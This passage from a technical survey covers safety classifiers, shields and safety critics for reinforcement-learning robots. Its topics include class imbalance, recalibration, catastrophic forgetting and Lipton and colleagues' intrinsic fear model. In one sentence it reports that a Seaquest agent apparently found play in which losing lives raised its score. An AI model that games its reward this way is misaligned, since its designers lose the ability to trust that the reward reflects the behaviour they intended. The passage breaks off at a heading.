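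A thousand clean episodes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, and it takes 3,000 clean episodes to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The trials have to be independent. Successive states of one walk are not, so 3,000 steps of a single episode provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The policy also has to stay the same, because clean episodes from last week's gait don't put a limit on how often today's gait fails.

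The rule also applies to testing the classifier. If it catches all 50 unsafe states in a test set, it may still miss up to about 6% of unsafe states in general. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, finding 50 unsafe states takes around 50,000 states. If those 50 come from only a handful of falls, the miss rate could be much higher than 6%.

### Weights, copies and separate buffers

The simplest remedy is a class weight, which multiplies the loss of every unsafe example by a number w. With w = 999, the pushes in the untrained network balance from the start. But the weight also changes what the network learns. For a state whose true risk is p, the best output is no longer p but

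q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

When each unsafe example counts 999 times as much as a safe one, a state with an average risk of 0.1% gets an output of 0.5. Such large weights also make training jerky, because many batches contain no unsafe examples while others contain one that counts 999 times.

*Oversampling* draws unsafe examples more often instead of giving them more weight. On average it has the same effect on the output as weighting, and the updates are smoother, but the network trains on the same thirty falls thousands of times and may memorise them. *Undersampling* discards safe examples. SMOTE creates artificial unsafe examples at points between an existing one and its near neighbours. This can go wrong when a robot has few recorded falls. The nearest neighbour of a fall to the left may be a fall to the right, and the point halfway between them is a robot standing upright, so SMOTE can label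 a safe state as unsafe.

During online learning, many programs keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and fill each batch from both at a fixed ratio. Ju, Peters and Arenz do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* so that their critic still trains on falls when the robot rarely falls. A fixed ratio acts like a class weight that increases as unsafe examples become rarer. If half of each batch is unsafe, each unsafe example effectively counts 99 times as much as a safe one when 1% of examples are unsafe, and 999 times as much when 0.1% are.

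There is little evidence on how much the second buffer contributes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the replay buffer for a classifier that imitates a human overseer's decisions to block the agent, but they gave the main competing method the same split, so comparing the two methods does not isolate its effect. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) trained a safety estimator while an agent learned to balance a pendulum. Violations fell by 37% with two buffers, but this seems to measure the benefit of the whole estimator rather than the second buffer alone.

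Rebalancing may not be necessary at all. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that it had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers of the time, and recommended training on the data as they come and then moving the threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alarm is worthwhile once the risk exceeds

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

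If a fall is 200 times as bad as a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening is a fall probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%. By Elkan's theorem, keeping only one in every 200 safe examples and using a threshold of 50% would lead to the same decisions, as long as the learned probabilities are right.

*On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, under mild conditions, moving the threshold and balancing the loss both converge to the best possible average of the accuracy on the two classes as the amount of data grows without limit. This doesn't help much when there are only thirty falls to learn from. For a neural network that learns from small batches, rebalancing at least ensures that every update includes some unsafe examples.

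### Turning the output back into a risk

After balanced training, an output of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% risk. Bayes' rule shows what it does mean. Let π be the base rate, and let L be the ratio between how common a state is among unsafe states and how common it is among safe ones. The true risk p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = L · π / (1 − π)

In balanced training the two classes are equally common, so the last factor is 1 and the network learns

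q / (1 − q) = L

Putting this into the first equation and solving for p gives

p = qπ / (qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π))

For an output of 0.9 and a base rate of 0.001, the numerator is 0.0009 and the denominator is 0.0009 + 0.0999. The risk is therefore about 0.9%, nine times the average but far below 90%. Elkan proves the general formula for any pair of base rates in training and in use.

The correction never changes the order of the states, so it makes no difference to a designer who finds the threshold by trial and error and keeps the base rate constant. It matters when someone compares the output with a limit such as a 1% risk of failure, or when the program subtracts a multiple of the output from the reward. Without the correction, the agent receives half of the maximum penalty in a state with an ordinary risk of 0.1%.

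The formula also depends on the network having learned L correctly. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that an equivalent formula is exact for a perfect model but does not account for the model's errors. These errors can be very large at low base rates. If an overconfident network outputs 0.999 where it should output 0.9, the corrected risk is 50% instead of 0.9%.

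An alternative is to recalibrate by fitting a curve from outputs to observed frequencies on data with the natural base rate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five public data sets, using classifiers made of many decision trees. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, reduced the error after SMOTE to 0.021. The formula could not correct SMOTE's output, because artificial examples change the mix of unsafe states as well as their number.

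On the most imbalanced data set, with 70 negative cases for every positive one, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 examples, because another sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed base rate.

Recalibration uses up scarce unsafe examples. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it. For a robot with thirty recorded falls, that would leave nine fewer falls to train on.

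### A fixed threshold that changes its meaning

Suppose each batch stays half unsafe while the robot improves and the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. The same output then stands for very different risks:

| Output | Risk at a base rate of 10% | Risk at 1% | Risk at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |

A shield with a fixed threshold of 0.9 intervenes at a risk of 50% at first, but at a risk of only 0.9% by the end. It becomes more than fifty times stricter just as the robot becomes competent. For the shield to keep intervening at a risk of 10%, its threshold would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.92 and then to 0.991.

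The program could recompute the threshold from the current base rate, but it has to estimate that rate from very few events. If 5 of the last 5,000 states were unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, even if the five were independent. The top of that range is about seven times the bottom, and the corrected risks are nearly as uncertain. The formula also assumes that the same dangers have only become rarer, which is doubtful for a robot whose gait has changed.

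Training without rebalancing avoids most of this, because the output estimates the risk directly. The estimate still lags behind the current risk, because the replay buffer contains older experience in which unsafe examples were more common.

### Oversampling with an adjusted threshold

The problem of the shifting base rate doesn't arise if the agent has stopped learning, as in three studies that deal with imbalance in different ways but all train the classifier on data from fixed policies.

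Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for situations in which an agent trained in simulation will make mistakes in the real world because it can't perceive something important. Their example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. They call a state a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that the agent can't distinguish from that state.

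The experiments used two simple games whose rules changed after training. In one, the agent catches falling fruit and can't see that some of it is now bad. In the other, a version of Flappy Bird, it can't see that some pipes are made of copper, which makes flying high dangerous. A simulated supervisor supplied the labels. The training program oversampled the blind spots until both classes were equally large, then trained a classifier. Using the 30% of the data held back without oversampling, it chose the threshold at which the predicted share of blind spots matched their share in the training data. This compensates for oversampling in yes-or-no decisions, but it doesn't turn the classifier's outputs into probabilities.

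How well it worked depended mostly on where the labels came from. With a lenient supervisor, who objects only to serious mistakes and so leaves fewer blind spots to learn from, the F1 scores on unseen states of the fruit game were:

- 0.700 when the supervisor judged the agent's actions in randomly chosen states
- 0.520 when the supervisor watched the agent play and corrected it
- 0.152 when the supervisor demonstrated the game and then judged what the agent would have done in the same states

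A good player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contained few of the states in which the agent would make its worst mistakes.

In Flappy Bird, the agent asked the supervisor for the right action whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. The average reward was −316 if it never asked and 13 if it always asked. With a classifier trained on corrections, it asked 14% of the time and scored −125. With one trained on the reviewed demonstrations, it asked 5% of the time and scored −373, which is worse than never asking. The program oversampled blind spots the same way in both cases, but this only copied those already in the data and could not add the missing ones.

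### Sampling near the boundary

Most safe states are so clearly safe that training on more of them adds little. A program can instead concentrate on states near the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Real-DRL* (2025) does this while the agent is learning, with one buffer for critical cases and another for the agent's ordinary experience. It draws a larger share of each batch from the critical cases as the physical system gets closer to its safety limit. These batches train the agent's own networks, though, not a separate safety classifier.

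*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to emergency stops. A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so it needs a controller that brings it to a stable stance. Here a state is unsafe if that controller could not reliably stop the robot without a fall or a collision. Labelling a state requires simulating the whole stop from that exact state, so each label takes a lot of computation.

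Their program starts with three recordings of a Unitree G1 robot picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. It labels some of the states and trains a first monitor. In each later round it adds three recordings, and takes many states from the stretches where the current monitor tends to be wrong and few from elsewhere. The results in simulation were:

| Sampling | Recordings | Labelled states | Unsafe states caught | Safe states recognised |
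|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

With about the same number of labels, sampling near the boundary caught almost ten percentage points more of the dangers than uniform sampling did. But it also drew on 54 recordings instead of 30, and some of the gain may come from that variety. A uniform sample of about 7,300 states from all 54 recordings would have shown how much, but Sun and colleagues don't report one. They do show that their method came close to the results from the full uniform data set with over 40% fewer labels.

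Choosing states by where they lie, before they are labelled, doesn't distort the risk estimates the way oversampling does, because the proportion of each kind of state that is unsafe stays the same. The monitor's training also used class weights, which do distort the estimates.

Unsafe states made up 27% to 30% of the data from the first round to the last, so this was hardly a test of learning when they are extremely rare. The monitor's alarms would be less reliable where unsafe states are rarer. At one threshold, it caught 94% of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 6.4% of safe ones. At those error rates, 86% of its alarms are correct if 30% of states are unsafe, but only 1.4% would be if 1 in 1,000 were unsafe.

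The monitor was also very sensitive to its threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.47 to 0.57, the share of unsafe states it missed rose from 0.6% to 18.5%, and the share of safe states it rejected fell from 38% to 1.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99% of unsafe states meets an industrial safety standard, but the monitor reaches that rate only at the setting where it rejects 38% of safe states.

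On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor trained on samples near the boundary caught 94.1% of unsafe states, compared with 88.7% for the one trained on about as many uniformly sampled labels. It also raised false alarms in 30% of safe states, compared with 18%. Because both rates rose, it's hard to say whether the monitor was better at telling safe from unsafe states or just flagged more states as unsafe.

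### Relabelling safe examples as unsafe

*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets more unsafe examples by relabelling suspicious safe ones as unsafe. Its main data set has 1,498 simulated drone flights, cut into windows of 25 successive readings of position and heading. A window is unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle during that window, so the classifier has to detect danger rather than predict it. The training data contain about 76 safe windows for every unsafe one.

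First, a separate network learns from expert annotations to score how erratic the flying is. The program converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations above the average for safe windows, and changes a "safe" label to "unsafe" with the probability

max(tanh(z − 3), 0)

A window less than 3 standard deviations above the average always keeps its label, while one at 3.5 has a 46% chance of getting a new label and one at 4 has a 76% chance. On average, relabelling changed 1,450 of the 61,803 training windows and raised the unsafe share from 1.3% to 3.4%.

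Recall on the test data rose from 0.498 to 0.814, while precision fell from 0.873 to 0.792. The F1 score rose from 0.633 to 0.801. Ayotunde and colleagues also tried 14 established methods for imbalanced data on the same network, and all of them had lower F1 scores than the plain network, which was trained on the unaltered data. The best method scored 0.631, SMOTE 0.556 and random undersampling 0.499. SMOTE and random undersampling both caught more dangers than the plain network but raised far more false alarms, as expected from balanced training with an uncorrected threshold. Their average precision across all thresholds was also lower than the plain network's, so a better threshold would not have fixed everything.

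Class weights scored 0.627, but this isn't evidence against them, because both classes got a weight of about 1. With the chosen setting, the weight formula levels off at about 100 examples per class, and both classes were much larger than that.

Relabelling succeeded for fairly ordinary reasons. The relabelled windows came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle on average, compared with 10.9 metres for the other safe windows, so the program had in effect widened the danger zone. A larger distance limit might have worked about as well. The method also used experts' annotations of erratic flying, which the 14 alternatives lacked and which agreed closely with the safety labels (a correlation of 0.885). About 1 test window in 14 was unsafe, compared with 1 in 77 in training, which favours any method that makes the classifier moderately more likely to label a window unsafe.

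A second data set came from a four-legged robot that a person steered through a forest. Here, "unsafe" means that the robot is stuck. The training data had only about three safe windows for every unsafe one. Relabelling raised the F1 score from 0.450 to 0.522, and random undersampling, which had done badly on the drone data, raised it to 0.485. The test set contained 22 unsafe windows, so each one changes recall by 4.5 percentage points.

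## Training data that change as the agent learns

In this section, an unsafe state is one from which failure is likely under the current policy, unless otherwise noted. As a robot gets better at walking, it produces fewer of the unsafe examples needed to train its safety classifier. If the replay buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps and 1% of them are unsafe early in training, the classifier has 1,000 unsafe examples. Once the robot walks well enough that only 0.001% of steps are unsafe, the classifier has one.

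### The forgetting cycle

At 50 steps a second, a buffer of 100,000 steps holds about 33 minutes of data, so after that much good walking it no longer contains any earlier fall. The fall has little influence even before then. A random batch of 256 contains two or three unsafe examples if the buffer holds 1,000 of them, and if it holds only one, the program draws it about once in 390 batches.

In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so training the classifier on safe states alone can change its estimates for unsafe ones. Each update that lowers the output for ordinary walking can also lower it for a steep forward lean, and no unsafe example pushes it back up. Eventually the classifier labels the lean safe, the shield stops intervening, and the robot leans too far and falls. The new fall enters the buffer, and the cycle can start again. Researchers call this loss of earlier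 learning *catastrophic forgetting*. It would not happen if the classifier kept its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state, because training on safe states would leave the entry for the lean unchanged.

A larger buffer only delays the problem. As Lipton and colleagues point out, states that the agent no longer visits make up a shrinking share of the training data, even if the program samples evenly from all the agent's past experience. A thousand unsafe examples among 100 million steps are again 0.001% of the data.

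### States, base rates and labels

As a robot improves, its training data change in several ways at once. First, it visits different states, because a faster gait takes it through tilts and speeds it never reached before. If the risk of each state stays the same, this is called *covariate shift*. The old examples are still correct, but they carry little information about the new states.

The base rate of unsafe states also falls. If the mix of states among them stays the same, this change is called *label shift*, and a program can correct the classifier's output with the base-rate formula from the previous section, without retraining.

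The correct label for a given state can change too. This is called *concept drift*. Suppose the half-trained robot fell in 40 of 100 stumbles of a certain kind, and the improved robot has since fallen in 2 of 100 stumbles of the same kind. A classifier trained on all 200 cases learns a risk of 21%, about ten times the current 2%, and only newer data can correct this estimate.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods for such changes and distinguishes changes the agent causes from external ones, such as a worn joint or an icy floor. The agent causes all the changes described so far, and they occur even when the environment stays the same.

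### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show how easily a standard algorithm falls into this cycle. The player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, with higher ground to the right, and starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each step moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to s. If the player goes past either edge, it falls off and the episode ends. A good player climbs towards the right edge and turns back before it falls.

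The agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN. It trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it collapsed into a policy of always moving right, over the edge. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network that has lost its examples of falls has every reason to estimate that further right is better.

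The remedy is the intrinsic fear penalty, which comes from a safety classifier F that Lipton and colleagues call the fear model. After a catastrophe, the program puts the states within the fear radius (the label horizon) into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. It never discards the dangerous ones, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. Half of each training batch for F comes from each buffer. The target for the Q-network becomes

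y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

(The paper's version of this formula leaves out γ.) The weight λ, called the fear factor, rises gradually from zero because applying large penalties in full from the start made training unstable. The penalty also affects decisions the agent makes before it enters the danger zone, because Q-learning passes expected losses back from each state to the states before it.

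In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of the game.

The results were less straightforward in Cart-Pole, a classic test in which a cart must keep a pole upright and fails if the pole tips over or the cart leaves the screen. The plain DQN kept failing at a constant rate. With a short fear radius, some of the agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps, while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model had learned its labels so closely that its output was above zero for exactly the five steps before a failure. By then it was too late to save the pole, just as the warning comes too late with a short label horizon in the chain with no way out. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent received a small penalty in mildly dangerous states. Lipton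 and colleagues settled on a radius of 20, and the agents then did far better than the plain DQN.

In the Atari experiments, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear led to higher scores and fewer lost lives. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, intrinsic fear raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without it. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had found a way of playing in which losing lives led to a higher score.

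It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from remembering dangers. Lipton and colleagues found that training the plain DQN on its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not help, so the penalty for coming close to a catastrophe seems to have been essential. In Freeway, the penalty probably helped by guiding an agent that otherwise had no reward to learn from, which has little to do with forgetting. The experiments did not include a fear model trained on an ordinary replay buffer, so they don't show what the permanent danger buffer added.

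### What the theorems cover

A penalty changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward it can cost. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η(π) be the average reward of policy π without penalties. Let π* be the best policy for the original reward and π̃ the best one for the penalised reward. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

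η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

Penalties would reduce the reward of π* by at most λε per step, and π̃ does at least as well as π* when penalties count. With a fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 1%, π̃ therefore earns at most 0.005 less per step than π*. With a fear factor of 40, the loss could be 0.4, a large part of the maximum reward. A wider fear radius enlarges the danger zone and can therefore increase ε. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes, so the Seaquest result does not contradict it.

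That theorem assumes a perfect fear model. The second one allows for a learned model, chosen from a class of classifiers 𝓕 because it makes the fewest errors on N samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors reduce the average return by an amount of the order of

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) · (VC(𝓕) + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ′)/(1 − γ′)

Here γ′ is the discount the agent plans with, which may be smaller than the true discount γ. The VC dimension, VC(𝓕), measures how flexible the class of classifiers 𝓕 is. If γ′ equals γ, the last term disappears and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

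The proof bounds the fear model's error rate by 3,200 · (VC(𝓕) + log(1/δ))/N. The constant is so large that a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 needs over 3.2 million samples before the bound falls below 100%.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem assumes the samples come from the states that the finished agent visits. During online learning, the program trains the next fear model on states visited by an agent that used the previous one. The new model then changes the agent's behaviour, and with it the states in which the model's errors matter. An appendix to the paper deals with this by adding a term proportional to

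λ ∫ |ωₜ₊₁(s) − ωₜ(s)| ds

where ωₜ(s) is how often the agent visits state s when it uses fear model number t. The integral is 0 if the old and new agents visit the same states equally often, and 2 if they have no states in common. If 10% of the visits move to other states, it is 0.2.

N does not appear in this term, so collecting more data from the old agent does not reduce it. Lipton and colleagues expect it to shrink as successive fear models become more alike, but they give no rate. A small change in the fear model can still make the agent switch to an entirely different route if two routes were almost equally good. The theorem shows that a fear model can tolerate a limited sample, but it leaves the effect of changing data in a term that nobody has bounded. The actual training batches don't fit the assumption either, since half of each batch comes from the danger buffer and the buffers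 mix data from many past policies.

### Keeping or discarding old data

A permanent danger buffer also keeps labels from policies that the agent abandoned long ago. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz accept this because they worry that a critic trained mostly on recent, safe walking would overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier kinds of failure. They use their buffer of unsafe steps as a long-term memory.

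Other methods discard old data on purpose. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. When the agent's algorithm learns only from its current policy, the model has a separate buffer that drops samples from older policies to keep the data relevant. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains language models to recover from unsafe reasoning, also discards old data. It stores pieces of reasoning that end at the first unsafe step, and removes the oldest when its fixed-size memory is full.

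Keeping records of old falls in the buffer causes the false alarms described earlier in states the robot can now handle. But if the program deletes those records and a later update brings back an old weakness, the robot has to fall again before the classifier can flag the danger.

Labels for states close to a fall probably stay accurate longer as the agent learns. A robot two steps from hitting the ground probably can't recover under any policy, while one 25 steps away might still recover with a better gait. A program could therefore keep the last few states of every fall permanently and delete the earlier ones after a set time. The old falls would then provide less advance warning, which is also the weakness of a short fear radius.

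Separate buffers can create another problem if the unsafe one contains old falls and the safe one contains only recent walking. Gait may then be the easiest way to tell the two apart. A classifier that learned to recognise the old gait would fit its training data well but label a fall in the new gait as safe. Drawing the safe examples from the same periods as the unsafe ones would remove this shortcut.

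Even fresh data can come from a different policy than the one a safety critic must judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic for a robot that handles a bag. A cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag, fills the replay buffer. In use, the critic has to judge the actions of a separate task policy, such as dragging the bag along the table, which it has hardly ever trained on.

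### A permanent table of mistakes

ShieldPPO, by Shperberg and colleagues, records the agent's mistakes in a table so that they aren't lost if a network forgets them. It adds this table to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. When an action in some state turns out to be catastrophic, the program stores the state and action, and a shield blocks that action in that state from then on. If the records are correct, the shield never blocks a safe action. The table doesn't depend on the agent's task, so other agents can use it too.

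Storing mistakes in a table works only if the world has separate, recurring states, the mistakes are few enough to store, and some outside process identifies each one as it happens. If the table grows too large, Shperberg and colleagues suggest deleting entries that the agent rarely meets, but that would bring back a form of forgetting. They also suggest a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored mistake but sometimes raises a false alarm.

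LavaGrid, a test environment for ShieldPPO, is a grid in which an agent walks to a goal and some squares may contain lava. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but there are around 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava arrangements, most of them extremely rare. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code for the arrangement, and all of the rarest arrangements share one code. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava.

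ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best route, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they learned to stand almost still. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group.

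LavaGrid suits a table unusually well because Shperberg and colleagues designed it so that one mistake gives the agent no information about any other. They also describe a network trained on the same mistakes, and a hybrid in which the table prevents repeated mistakes and the network generalises, but they tested neither. Their experiment therefore shows the value of remembering mistakes perfectly when generalising from them is useless.

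On a real robot, the same state almost never recurs, so the table would hardly ever have a match to trigger the shield. A network can recognise a lean similar to one it was trained on, but it may lose that ability later in training.

In *A Rule-based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) try to prevent mistakes permanently, and to generalise from them, by storing rules. After each crash, an outside analyst, normally a human expert, examines the recording and supplies rules that forbid the mistake and others like it without forbidding any safe action. After a rear-end collision, for example, the new rules should prevent all rear-end collisions. In a highway driving simulation, fewer than thirty rules were enough to prevent every kind of collision that came up in training. The method also outperformed its competitors, including ShieldPPO and a version of it adapted to continuous states.

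This leaves the hard part to the expert, who must find the cause of the crash and judge how far to generalise from it. Such rules don't go out of date when the agent's policy changes, but they can when the environment changes. For example, a safe following distance on a dry road may be too short on ice.

### When the environment changes as well

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot's body changes during training. Their simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, had to run as fast as it could without exceeding 3.2 metres a second. Every million steps, it lost a leg or got one back.

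One of the methods they tested was elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, a common remedy for forgetting. After each task, it estimates how important each network weight θᵢ was, and during later tasks it adds the penalty

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where Fᵢ is the importance, θᵢ* is the value at the end of the old task, and λ now sets the strength of this penalty. Safe EWC, first proposed in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), also subtracts the cost of safety violations from the reward. The table gives averages over tasks and five runs. "Forgetting" is the reward lost on returning to a task, relative to the range of rewards, and the cost counts speeding.

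| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO, which limits the cost | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay of old tasks | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

CPO (constrained policy optimization) kept the cost low but forgot the most. EWC alone did not reduce forgetting here and left the cost high. Replaying old experience reduced forgetting, but the runner barely learned to run, which explains much of its low cost. Safe EWC offered the best compromise, although its cost varied widely, with a standard deviation of 452.

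Coursey and colleagues also tried giving less protection to weights associated with violations, so that the agent could unlearn unsafe behaviour more easily. The cost stayed at 6,294, so easier unlearning did not teach the agent safe behaviour.

Another of their tests used a robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, but CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, and an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to hit the mug. The replay method could not run reliably on this benchmark because it ran out of memory.

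These results concern forgetting in policies, and safety classifiers may behave differently. EWC also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins, which Coursey and colleagues told their agents. An agent whose gait changes slightly with every update has no clear boundary between tasks at which to save its weights.

EWC's penalty only discourages changes, so a large enough reward can override it. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. The method starts with a policy that is safe on an old task and calculates how far each network weight can move while the policy still provably chooses a safe action in every state where some action is unsafe. If a weight leaves this range while the agent learns a new task, the method moves it back to the edge of the range.

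They tested this on a small grid with holes in the ice, and moved the holes for the new task. All the agents that continued training mastered the new map. Back on the old map, agents with ordinary training still chose safely in 88% of the squares next to a hole, but only one in ten stayed out of the holes. With EWC, six in ten did. With SafeAdapt, all ten did, and nine still reached the goal. An agent can fail after forgetting only a little, because one wrong move on its usual route is enough to put it in a hole. But SafeAdapt needs a finite set of states and a complete list of unsafe actions, and an agent with such a list would not need to learn a safety classifier.

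Retraining may be unnecessary if the shield can recognise what has changed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions learned in advance:

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

When friction, mass or gravity changes, the program recalculates the weights b from the latest steps by least squares. The networks that compute the functions g stay the same, so they don't lose what they learned earlier. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and rejects those that would bring the agent too close to an obstacle. It adds a safety margin that grows with its recent prediction errors.

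In simulated navigation tasks, combining the shield with an additional safety term in training reduced violations and kept the reward competitive, even with physical parameters outside the training range. The shield had to infer these parameters, while the competing methods received the true values. Learning the functions g took a million steps of data collected beforehand. The designer also has to supply the formula for what counts as too close, so the shield learns how the robot moves but not which states are dangerous. It typically predicts only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate over longer horizons.

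## Predicting failures that lie many steps ahead

A robot that takes 50 control steps per second and needs half a second to regain its balance must get a warning at least 25 steps before a fall. Labels over a fixed horizon give this warning only if the designer picks the right horizon, and a model that predicts the robot's motion one step at a time soon becomes unreliable. A safety critic estimates the risk Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. It learns to predict distant failures by *bootstrapping*, which means learning partly from its own estimate for the next state. In this section, unless otherwise stated, an unsafe state is one from which failure is likely under the current policy.

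### How a failure signal travels backwards

Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. For each recorded step from s to s′, the training program moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action the policy would take in s′, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. In a failure state the target is 1. In any other state it is the estimated risk of the next step, slightly reduced.

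Suppose s₁ leads to s₂, then to s₃ and then to the failure state s₄, whatever the agent does. All estimates start at 0 and γ is 0.9. In each sweep, the program replaces every estimate with its target, using the values from the previous sweep:

| Sweep | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
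| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A single failure has produced graded risk estimates for the whole chain, without anyone having to choose a label horizon. Bootstrapping can also combine information from separate episodes. Suppose one episode passes through s₂ and ends in failure, and another reaches its time limit in s₂. A horizon rule labels every state in the second episode safe, but the critic still raises its risk estimate for the state that came before s₂ in that episode.

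But the signal moves back only one step per sweep, so it takes eleven sweeps to arrive from a failure ten steps away. A neural network takes longer, because each update moves its estimate only part of the way to the target and random batches rarely contain the right steps in the right order. Errors also move backward, so if the estimate for s₃ is too low, the estimates for s₂ and s₁ will be too low as well.

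### What the discount hides

If the agent is certain to fail in n steps, the estimate settles at γⁿ. More generally, it settles at the probability that the agent fails before a random cut-off, which has a 1 − γ chance of happening at each step. On average, the cut-off comes after 3.3 steps when the discount γ is 0.7, and after 100 steps when it is 0.99.

The next table shows how this affects a shield that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 0.1. The last column is for a half-trained robot that has a 0.2% chance of falling at each step, or one fall every 500 steps on average.

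| Discount | Output ten steps before a certain failure | Longest warning of a certain failure | Output during ordinary walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 6 steps | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 21 steps | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 steps | 0.17 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the shield treats a state that is certain to end in failure ten steps later as safe. Raising the factor to 0.99 makes the shield block that state, but it also blocks every step of ordinary walking, because small risks add up over a long horizon.

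Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a discount of 0.7, an output of 0.028 can mean that failure is certain in ten steps or that there is a 4% chance of failure on the next step. The designer may want to block the first case and allow the second, but no threshold can separate them because their outputs are the same.

### Pre-training a safety critic

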